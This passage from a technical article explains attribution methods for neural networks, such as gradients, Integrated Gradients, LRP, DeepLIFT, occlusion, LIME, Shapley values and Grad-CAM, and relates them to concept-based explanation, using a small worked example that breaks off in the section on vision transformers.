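# Attribution Methods for Neural Networks and Their Relation to Concept-Based Explanation

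## Basic terms: pixels, concepts and importance

Attribution methods explain an output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. When the input is a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, a coloured overlay in which warmer areas mark the pixels that contributed more. Concept-based methods explain the same output by scoring patterns the model has learned, such as "wheel" or "lemon peel", instead of pixels. Both serve mainly to explain neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, not from rules a programmer wrote.

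Anyone with access to a network can print out those numbers, but there are far too many for a person to work out from them why the network gave a particular output. ResNet50, an image classifier often used in this literature, has about 25 million. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, gives examples of why people want explanations: a clinician may need to see which area of a scan led to a diagnosis, a developer may suspect that a recruitment tool weighs some demographic groups unfairly, and railway engineers may have to find out why a system misread its sensor data.

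### From pixels to logits

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a classifier that takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs to sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. Each of its layers computes new numbers from those of the layer before.

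The basic unit of a layer is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. In a convolutional network, the type that Zeiler and Fergus used, a neuron in an early layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position. One set of weights, called a filter, therefore produces a grid of responses, called a feature map. The first layer in their network has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and ends in 96 maps of 55 by 55 values. After the fifth layer there are 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 numbers in total.

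An image's activation at a layer is the vector of numbers that the layer produces for it. Zeiler and Fergus projected strong activations back into pixels to find what caused them. The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to more specific things such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background, which became clear only from the projections because the images that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common.

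The final layers combine the activations into one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function then converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall, so explanations often target the logit instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using logits to generate artificial images typical of a class. Newer networks called vision transformers cut the picture into patches and let distant patches interact directly, but they also pass activations from layer to layer, so the same terms apply.

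For what follows it helps to cut the network in two at some chosen layer. Let x be the image, let h be everything from the pixels up to that layer, and let g be the rest. Then h turns the image into an activation, a = h(x), and g turns the activation into logits, so that the whole network is

f(x) = g(h(x)).

The cut doesn't change the network. A pixel affects the output through all of f, whereas a pattern already represented in the activation affects it only through g. (Notation varies, and some authors use g for the first part and h for the second.) If the cut is at the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, g usually just computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant.

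The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels gives the rate at which the logit changes when each pixel value is changed very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large gradient to mean that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. The gradient with respect to the activations is calculated the same way, with g in place of f.

### Two explanations of one prediction

Suppose the network correctly classifies a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn. An attribution method assigns a number to every pixel, and the resulting heatmap might show high values over the dog's head and low values over the lawn. A concept-based method starts from the activation and might return a short list in which "dog head" has a high score and "grass" a low one.

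The heatmap shows where in the image the prediction came from, but not which property of that place mattered, since the shape of the muzzle, the brown and white markings and the texture of the fur all occupy the same pixels. The list of concepts shows what mattered, but by itself it gives no location. Thomas Fel and his co-authors draw this contrast between "where" and "what" throughout their work. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that finds concepts and then maps them back onto the image. One of its examples is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 had labelled "shovel". A conventional heatmap marked regions of the picture but did not explain the error. The concept analysis found two influential patterns, "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they shovel snow from a driveway. The training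 images probably did not include astronauts' trousers.

People supply the names in such a list. The method itself finds a direction in the space of activations, called a concept activation vector (CAV). Someone then looks at the pieces of images that score highest along that direction and decides that they show ski pants. This interpretation can be wrong even when the mathematics is sound.

### Presence and importance

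Concept methods describe an activation as a mixture. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the concept activation vectors, the activation is approximately

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ,

where the concept coefficient uᵢ measures how strongly concept i is present in this image. A good mixture rebuilds the activation closely. It does not follow that every strong ingredient affects the output. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, make the point with grass: a "grass" concept may be needed to characterise the activation for a St Bernard image and still not be crucial for classifying the dog.

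For example, suppose we cut the network at the penultimate layer, where "grass" has a coefficient of 6 and "dog head" a coefficient of 3. If each unit of "grass" adds 0.1 to the St Bernard logit and each unit of "dog head" adds 2, grass contributes 0.6 and the head contributes 6. Grass has twice the presence of the head but a tenth of its importance, because importance depends on both a concept's coefficient and how much that concept affects g's output. *VisionLogic* (2025) does the same calculation for individual features of the last layer, multiplying a feature's activation by the weight that connects it to a class to get its contribution to that class.

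Importance also depends on the class, since each class has its own weights. A lawn might add the same amount to the logits for St Bernard and for Leonberger, another large breed. The lawn would then matter to both scores but not to the choice between them. The selection procedure in *VisionLogic* therefore adds up each feature's contributions to the competing classes as well as to the predicted one.

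Presence and importance can differ in real networks too. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test photographs and recorded, for each position, the activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several subjects, the strongest map responded to human faces, but the class probability dropped when the square covered the dog. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, both measures were most sensitive to the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". Three pictures cannot show how common the mismatch is, but they do show that the strength of an activation is not a reliable measure of its importance.

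Something that is not in the picture can also matter. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes neurons that encode the absence of a concept, meaning that their activation falls when the matching pattern is present. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, channels that respond to features of one class often also respond to the absence of features from a closely related class. For example, the network recognises a Border Collie with a partly hidden snout more confidently when nothing specific to a Leonberger is in view. The evidence for the general pattern is qualitative. If the pattern holds widely, it is especially awkward for heatmaps, because a missing feature has no pixels of its own to colour.

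### Local and global explanations

A local explanation concerns one image, and a global explanation concerns a whole class. Heatmaps are local, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, pointed out that a user has to look through them one at a time and form an impression of how important a concept is to a class. For example, if the ears are brighter in the heatmap of one cat photograph than in that of another, the user still has to judge how important ears are to the class "cat". The paper's method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), gives a single number for a concept and a class. For stripes and zebras, it is the share of zebra images for which moving the activation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit.

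Concepts suit global explanation because the same concept can recur across many images, while a pixel in the top left corner shows something different each time. For the class "chain saw", the CRAFT method produced six concepts, each with a score for the class as a whole. Its developers read them as the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the engine and the blade are parts of a chain saw, but the other four tend to appear around one, and a global explanation can reveal such associations.

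However, a class-wide score can mislead about a single image, especially a misclassified one, because the concepts that usually matter for a class may not be the ones behind that prediction. Fel and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 for scoring concepts image by image and building the global account from the results. One of their measures, prevalence, counts how often each concept is the most important one in images of a class. For "espresso", the predominant concept was the coffee in the cup, and others included the cup's handle and the foam.

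### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about systems that process language, but the distinction applies equally to images. A heatmap centred on the St Bernard's head is plausible because people also recognise dogs by their heads. If the network had in fact relied on the lawn, the faithful heatmap would mark the lawn and would look like a malfunction. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and takes its explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

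They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Good performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would soon do better with its help, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

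Tests of faithfulness therefore examine the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the existing ones:

- Two models that make the same predictions use the same reasoning.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reasons similarly about both.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

The last assumption underlies the most common check on a heatmap, which is to erase the parts marked as important and see whether the output changes. The paper does not endorse this assumption, and it is easy to doubt, because a muzzle and a pair of ears may matter a good deal together but little separately. The paper also objects to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two disagree, and it is more useful to ask how faithful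 a method is for a given model and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

### Origins of the two approaches

Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient maps for deep image classifiers in 2013, crediting a similar technique from 2010. Zeiler and Fergus released their experiments with the grey square, the method now known as occlusion, in the same year and published them at a computer-vision conference in 2014. Kim and colleagues published TCAV, a concept-based method, in 2018 under a title that placed it "beyond feature attribution". TCAV required a person to collect example images for each concept, but later methods found the concepts automatically.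 *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) nearly joined the two approaches. It took the relevance values that an attribution method assigns to a network's internal channels on the way back to the pixels, and used them as importance scores for the concepts that the channels encode. In 2023 Fel and colleagues showed that the quantity underlying TCAV is itself a gradient, taken with respect to concept coefficients instead of pixels. They proposed treating every measure of concept importance as an attribution method applied to those coefficients.

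## How attribution methods compute importance for pixels

An attribution method takes a function f that outputs a single number, an input x and, in most cases, a baseline x′ to compare it with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attribution at x relative to x′ as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to f(x). For an image classifier, the features are the pixels and f is usually the logit of one class, but f can also be another score. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) produces heatmaps for the similarity score of two face photographs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) produces a heatmap over a training image for a score that estimates how much that image influenced a later prediction.

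The definition does not say how to measure a contribution. A small function shows how far the answers can differ:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1),

with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output rises with the sum of the two features until it reaches 1, and then it stays flat. One can think of x₁ as a dog's muzzle and x₂ as its ears, either of which is enough to bring the score for "dog" to its maximum. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a tiny network that computes this function to illustrate saturation, the state in which a feature has already had its full effect and small changes to it do nothing. The network has one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = 1 − h. Between the baseline and the input, the output goes from 0 to 1.

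### Gradients

The gradient itself, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the score that takes the least computation. It needs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which yields the gradients for all pixels at once. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour values.

At (1, 1) both gradients are zero. The features add up to 2, so a small change to either leaves the sum above 1 and the output unchanged.

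Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model this is weight times value, which is each feature's exact contribution. In a deep network it is only an approximation, and it does not help here, because 1 × 0 is still 0. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) gives a smooth function with the same problem. When x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises by about 0.993, but its gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034.

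Gradient times input scores can also jump when the input changes only slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU neuron with a bias of −10, which outputs x − 10 when x is above 10 and zero otherwise. When x is just below 10, the method assigns zero to both the feature and the bias. When x is just above 10, the output is still close to zero, but the method assigns slightly more than 10 to the feature and −10 to the bias.

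Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look like noise, since the gradient of a deep network varies erratically between almost identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients:

(1/N) Σₙ ∂f(x + εₙ)/∂xᵢ.

SmoothGrad requires N backward passes. Bacha and George used 50 noisy copies, with noise whose standard deviation was 10% of the pixel range. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of f. This does not hold for the many implementations that average absolute values instead. In the worked example, a noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if the noise lowers the sum of the features from 2 to below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for each feature, the chance of this is less than one in a trillion. With 0.5 it is about 8%, and each feature scores about 0.08. So although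 SmoothGrad makes maps cleaner, it does little to reduce saturation.

Guided backpropagation modifies the backward pass so that every ReLU also discards negative signals. The resulting pictures are sharp, but they leave out evidence against the class and change surprisingly little when someone replaces the network's weights with random ones.

### Integrated Gradients and other paths

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, uses the formula

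IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If the baseline is black, the points along this line are copies of the input image at increasing brightness.

In the worked example, the line passes through the points (α, α), where the function equals min(2α, 1). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each integral is 0.5. Each feature moves by 1, so both scores are 0.5. The gradient does not exist at the corner, α = 0.5, but a single point adds nothing to an integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows more generally that the scores for networks built from ReLU and max functions agree with those for smooth approximations of them.

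The two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output. This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's rate of change. Integrating this sum over the path gives f(x) − f(x′). The argument works for any path with the same endpoints, so the choice of path affects only how the total is divided among the features. For example, if x₁ rises from 0 to 1 before x₂ starts to change, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. One formal argument for the straight line is that it treats interchangeable features alike.

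A program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient computations. With too few points, completeness no longer holds. In the worked example, five gradients taken at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would give each feature 0.4 instead of 0.5. With a baseline of zero and a single gradient taken at the input, the method reduces to gradient times input.

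The choice of baseline causes more problems than the calculation. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every pixel that equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, a dog's black nose gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. Several variants change the baseline or the path. Expected Gradients averages the result over many baselines from the training data, which multiplies the computation by the number of baselines. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step. Guided Integrated Gradients chooses its path step by step to avoid regions where the gradients are unhelpful.

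### Propagation rules

Another way around zero gradients is to change the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output f(x), which it treats as a quantity of "relevance", and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and the sum in the denominator runs over everything that feeds into j. Because the denominator can come close to zero, one common variant adds a small constant ε to it. Another variant, the αβ-rule, divides the positive and the negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by α and β. All of these cost about one backward pass. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), relevance stays constant from layer to layer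 except for the share that the constants in the neurons (the biases) and the stabiliser ε absorb.

That exception applies in the worked example. The output is y = 1 − h, and h is 0 at the input (1, 1), so the constant 1 accounts for the whole output and receives all the relevance, leaving none for the features.

A different network, with s = x₁ + x₂ and y = s − ReLU(s − 1), computes the same function for non-negative inputs. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 follows only positive contributions, so it assigns all the relevance to s and then 0.5 to each feature. Under the same rule, both features in the first network still get 0. The scores therefore depend on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes, which is Sundararajan and colleagues' main objection to such methods. The basic rule, however, gives 0 for both features in both networks. Shrikumar and colleagues had already noted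 that the original LRP rules, apart from changes for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input backward through the network. It first runs the reference input and stores every neuron's activation, then runs the actual input and compares the activations. For a neuron with a single input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a multiplier, which is the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input (Δoutput/Δinput). Multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do.

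In the worked example, the quantity that enters the ReLU, 1 − x₁ − x₂, falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input, a change of −2. The hidden neuron h falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier across the ReLU is the ratio of these changes, 0.5, although the gradient at the input is 0. The weights from each feature to h and from h to the output are all −1, so the multiplier from each feature to the output is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

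DeepLIFT also removes the jump in the ReLU with the constant of −10. When x is just above 10, the score is x − 10, which is close to zero. As with Integrated Gradients, the user has to choose the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used all zeros for handwritten digits, because those images have a black background. For DNA sequences, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of each sequence.

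### Removing parts of the image

Occlusion, the grey-square test of Zeiler and Fergus, needs no gradients at all. The score for hiding a region p behind a neutral value is

f(x) − f(x with p replaced).

In the worked example, setting x₁ to 0 leaves f(0, 1) = 1, so x₁ scores 1 − 1 = 0, and x₂ also scores 0. The gradient gives the same zeros, but it does so because it considers only tiny changes. Occlusion makes a large change, but it hides only one feature at a time, and the other feature is enough to keep the output at 1. A patch that covered both features would score 1.

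Occlusion also takes a forward pass for every region. A 224 by 224 pixel image needs 50,176 passes if each region is a single pixel, or about 500 if each is a 10 by 10 patch. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that occluding one pixel at a time can take several hours for one image.

Several methods hide many regions at once, at random, and then work out from the results which regions mattered. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Let zᵢ be 1 if region i is visible and 0 if a mask hides it. LIME chooses the coefficients φ that minimise

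Σ π(z) × (f(x masked by z) − φ₀ − φ₁z₁ − … − φ_d z_d)²,

usually with a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. The weights π(z) count masked images more heavily when they are more similar to the original.

LIME's scores depend heavily on those weights. In the worked example, the output is 0 for the mask that hides both features and 1 for the other three. If all four masks count equally and there is no penalty, LIME gives each feature 0.5. If the complete input has a weight of 1, the two inputs with one feature hidden have 0.5 each and the blank input has 0.1, each score drops to 0.2. Both scores approach zero as the weight of the blank input does. Changing the weights can therefore move LIME from the result of Integrated Gradients to that of occlusion, even though the model stays the same.

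RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) skips the fitting. A region's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

(1/N) Σₙ f(x masked by zₙ) × zₙᵢ / p,

where p is the probability that a region stays visible. If each feature is visible half the time, the average output whenever x₁ is visible is 1, and likewise for x₂, so both score 1. RISE scores are good for ranking regions but do not divide up the output. The number of masks sets the cost. Zhang and Günther ran a version of RISE for comparing faces with 500 masks per pair of images, each made of ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels.

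Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics. They divide the variance of the output over random masks into a part due to each region alone and parts due to regions in combination. The total index of region i is the share of the variance that remains, on average, after fixing all the other regions:

Sᵢ = E[Var(f | all zⱼ with j ≠ i)] / Var(f).

With four equally likely masks in the worked example, x₁ alone accounts for a third of the variance, x₂ alone for a third and their interaction for a third, so each total index is 2/3. If a region's total index is much larger than its individual share, this suggests that other regions can substitute for it or that it depends on them. A single heatmap does not normally show this.

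The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly the output statistically depends on whether a region is visible. It compares how often each combination of mask value and output occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent. The simplest version adds up the squared differences, which gives 1/16 for each feature in the example. Both Sobol indices and HSIC show that a region affected the output, but not whether the region raised or lowered it.

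All of these methods depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares and noise introduce sharp edges, which may be features of some class. They add that blurring may not remove much information, because modern networks handle blurred images well. The altered images are often off-manifold, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a network's output on them may have little to do with the original picture.

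### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. For attribution, the participants are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering. In other words, features enter one at a time in random order, and each one's score is the average change in the output when it enters.

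The worked example has two orderings. If x₁ enters first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ enters first, the roles are reversed. Each feature's average contribution is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Occlusion gives each feature 0 because it considers only the case in which that feature enters last.

Each ordering is also a path from the baseline to the input that changes one feature at a time. The Shapley value averages over all such paths, whereas Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. The methods agree here because the example is symmetric. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Along the diagonal x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ and none to x₂. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does the same. Shapley values give each feature one half, since the output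 stays at 0 until both are present. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the Rescale result misleading here because both inputs are relevant to a minimum, and have added a second rule, RevealCancel, that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

The exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. For images, users therefore score a modest number of segments instead of pixels, or they sample orderings at random. Even one ordering takes as many runs of the network as there are features. KernelSHAP is a shortcut that uses the same kind of linear fit as LIME with the weights

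π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)],

where m is the number of visible features and C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose them. The formula gives infinite weight to the complete and the blank input, so the fit has to match the output exactly at both. In the worked example this forces φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, and since the two remaining masks have equal weight, the solution is again 0.5 and 0.5. With all masks included, KernelSHAP reproduces the Shapley values exactly. In practice it uses a sample of the masks and gives an estimate.

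### Five choices behind a score

The methods above have given the same two features scores of 0, 0.08, 0.2, 0.5, 2/3 and 1, though every calculation was correct. Such differences are also common on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their survey, they trace such disagreements to five choices and use these to compare the families of methods. The last column of the table shows how each choice applies to the worked example.

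| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 0.5 each if an absent feature becomes 0; 0.25 each if the other feature reveals its value |
| Reference | What to compare the input with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.5 each with (0, 0); 0 each with (1, 0) |
| Path | How to get from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants | 0.5 each on the diagonal; 1 and 0 if x₁ moves first |
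| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs to try, and how much each counts | LIME, occlusion, RISE | LIME scores anywhere from 0.5 down to 0, depending on the weights |
| Conservation rule | What quantity to pass back through the network | LRP, DeepLIFT | 0 each with basic LRP; 0.5 each with DeepLIFT |

The value function is the least obvious of the five. The usual "interventional" version sets absent features to reference values, whether or not the result is realistic. The "conditional" version averages the output over all data that match the present features. Suppose half the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). If x₁ is 1, then x₂ must also be 1. The average output is 0.5 with no features known and 1 with either one known, so the two features share the increase of 0.5 equally and each gets 0.25.

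The conditional version would give credit to x₂ even if the model were simply f = x₁ and ignored x₂, because x₂ reveals the value of x₁. The interventional version avoids this but has to run the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey report that some researchers recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Others, working on risk management, object to scores that rest on impossible inputs.

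Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Users of the scores therefore need to decide first which comparison interests them. An attribution of zero for the muzzle is correct if they want to know how the "dog" score would change if the muzzle alone disappeared, but useless for explaining why that score is high. Guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the network's weights, however, is a defect regardless of the comparison.

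One simpler way to sort the methods is by how much access to the model they need. Occlusion, LIME, RISE, Sobol indices, HSIC and KernelSHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work on a model that someone else runs behind an online interface. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT need access to the network's internals but require far fewer passes through it.

Attribution methods can also be grouped by scope, and all the methods above are local. Stefani and colleagues describe a global method as one that averages local attributions over the data, but an average of heatmaps from different photographs means little. SAGE, a Shapley-based method, is global in a more useful sense. It measures how much each feature adds to the model's average performance on a dataset, rather than to its output for a single input.

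### Class activation maps and why they are coarse

Class activation methods score positions in an inner layer of a convolutional network and then enlarge the result to the size of the photograph. The original version, class activation mapping (CAM), works for networks in which the last convolutional layer leads to the logits in two simple steps. The network averages each feature map Aᵏ over all its positions, and the logit for class c is a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant. Because averaging and adding can trade places, the logit is also the average, over all positions (i, j), of

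Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏ(i, j),

plus the constant. CAM displays this quantity as a heatmap. Over the positions of the last layer it is an exact division of the logit.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other final layers by replacing the weights with averaged gradients:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(i, j), map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ(i, j)),

where Z is the number of positions. The ReLU removes evidence against the class. If the network does end in an average and a weighted sum, every gradient equals wₖᶜ/Z, so Grad-CAM reproduces the positive part of CAM up to a constant factor. The cost is one forward pass and a short backward pass.

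Grad-CAM relies on gradients, so it also misses features whose effect on the output has saturated. If x₁ and x₂ in the worked example are the two positions of a single feature map, both gradients are 0, so α is 0 and the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank. Ablation-CAM weights a feature map by the relative drop in the logit after switching the whole map off. Here the weight would be (1 − 0)/1 = 1, and both positions would score 1. Ablation-CAM needs an extra forward pass for each feature map, and so does Score-CAM, which masks the input image with each enlarged feature map. A modern network can have two thousand feature maps in its last layer.

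HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, whereas Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over all positions. In networks that end by averaging over positions, the two methods give the same result because the gradients are the same everywhere, and Zhang and Günther measured practically identical scores for them on ImageNet. The methods differ in face recognition networks, which keep the positions separate. Grad-CAM's averaged weights have no justification in these networks, and Zhang and Günther found its maps spatially inconsistent.

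The last convolutional layer of such a network often has only 7 by 7 positions, so the heatmap for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph consists of 49 numbers, each covering a 32 by 32 pixel square. Interpolating between them produces the familiar soft blobs but adds no information. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) gives the usual reason for accepting the low resolution, which is that the last convolutional layer should offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

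Enlarging the map also assumes that each value describes the pixels directly beneath it. This is doubtful in principle, because a neuron's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, grows over successive layers. The field covers 3 by 3 pixels after one 3 by 3 filter, 5 by 5 after two, and may cover most of the image after dozens of layers.

Zhang and Günther designed FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation) to find which pixels affect the activation at each position in the 7 by 7 map. For a given position, FAME follows the gradient to alter the photograph in 500 steps, bringing the activation there towards zero. Each step changes a pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. FAME then marks the pixels that have changed most. If the assumption were correct, the marked pixels would all lie within the square underneath the position.

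When a ResNet101 processed a photograph of a bear, some positions corresponded to local parts such as the head or an ear, but others drew on large parts of the body and the background. Among face recognition networks, positions in a shallow network were fairly local. In deeper networks, positions along the top edge of the map collected information from the middle of the face, so a Grad-CAM blob near the hairline could reflect the nose.

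The evidence is qualitative. Zhang and Günther show one ImageNet photograph and one face, and they do not measure how far positions typically stray. FAME marks pixels that can reduce an activation, but this does not establish how much the activation originally depended on each pixel. Blurring also makes the marks look slightly wider. The result fits what is known about receptive fields, so it is reasonable to treat the location of a Grad-CAM blob as approximate, especially in deep networks, but the result does not show that the maps are usually wrong. FAME can produce heatmaps for logits at pixel resolution, but its 500 steps make it slow.

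### What transformers change

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. A common model, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector called a token. An extra class token collects information for the final prediction. In each attention layer, every token receives a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from all the tokens. To compute the weights, the layer compares each token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of all the tokens, then applies a softmax so that the weights add up to 1.

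Methods that only need outputs or gradients work on vision transformers without modification. Bacha and George, for example, computed their gradient maps for both transformers and convolutional networks. Grad-CAM is less suited to transformers because a token can draw on every patch from the first attention layer onwards, so there is even less reason to assume that a late token describes the patch at its own position. Stefani and colleagues cite a medical imaging study in which experts found Grad-CAM maps from convolutional networks more coherent than those from transformers, although the transformers classified more accurately. Zhang and Günther left transformers to future work.

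Attention weights seem to explain a model's output because they record how heavily each token is weighted in computing the others. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the residual connections that carry each token forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. The class token's row in the final matrix gives one score per patch.

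Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and attention rollout gives the same map for every class. The weights also don't reflect what the value vectors contain. Sarpong and Commey add that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

A later method, which Stefani and colleagues use under the name ViTLRP, weights the attention by its effect on the logit. For each layer it computes

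Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A × R)⁺,

where I is the identity matrix, ∇A is the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention weights, R is their relevance under an LRP-type rule, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The product is entry by entry, and "heads" are the parallel sets of attention weights within a layer. As in rollout, the matrices are then multiplied across layers. The result depends on the class, but it still ignores negative evidence, and it still consists of 196 numbers enlarged to the size of the image.

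LRP has two difficulties in transformers. One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the entries by the same positive number scales the mean and standard deviation equally, so the output stays the same. The scores from gradient times input therefore add up to zero across this step, whatever the output was, and the relevance that should pass through it is lost.

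Attention causes the opposite problem because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. For a product o = u × v, gradient times input assigns u × v to each factor, so the attributions sum to twice the output.

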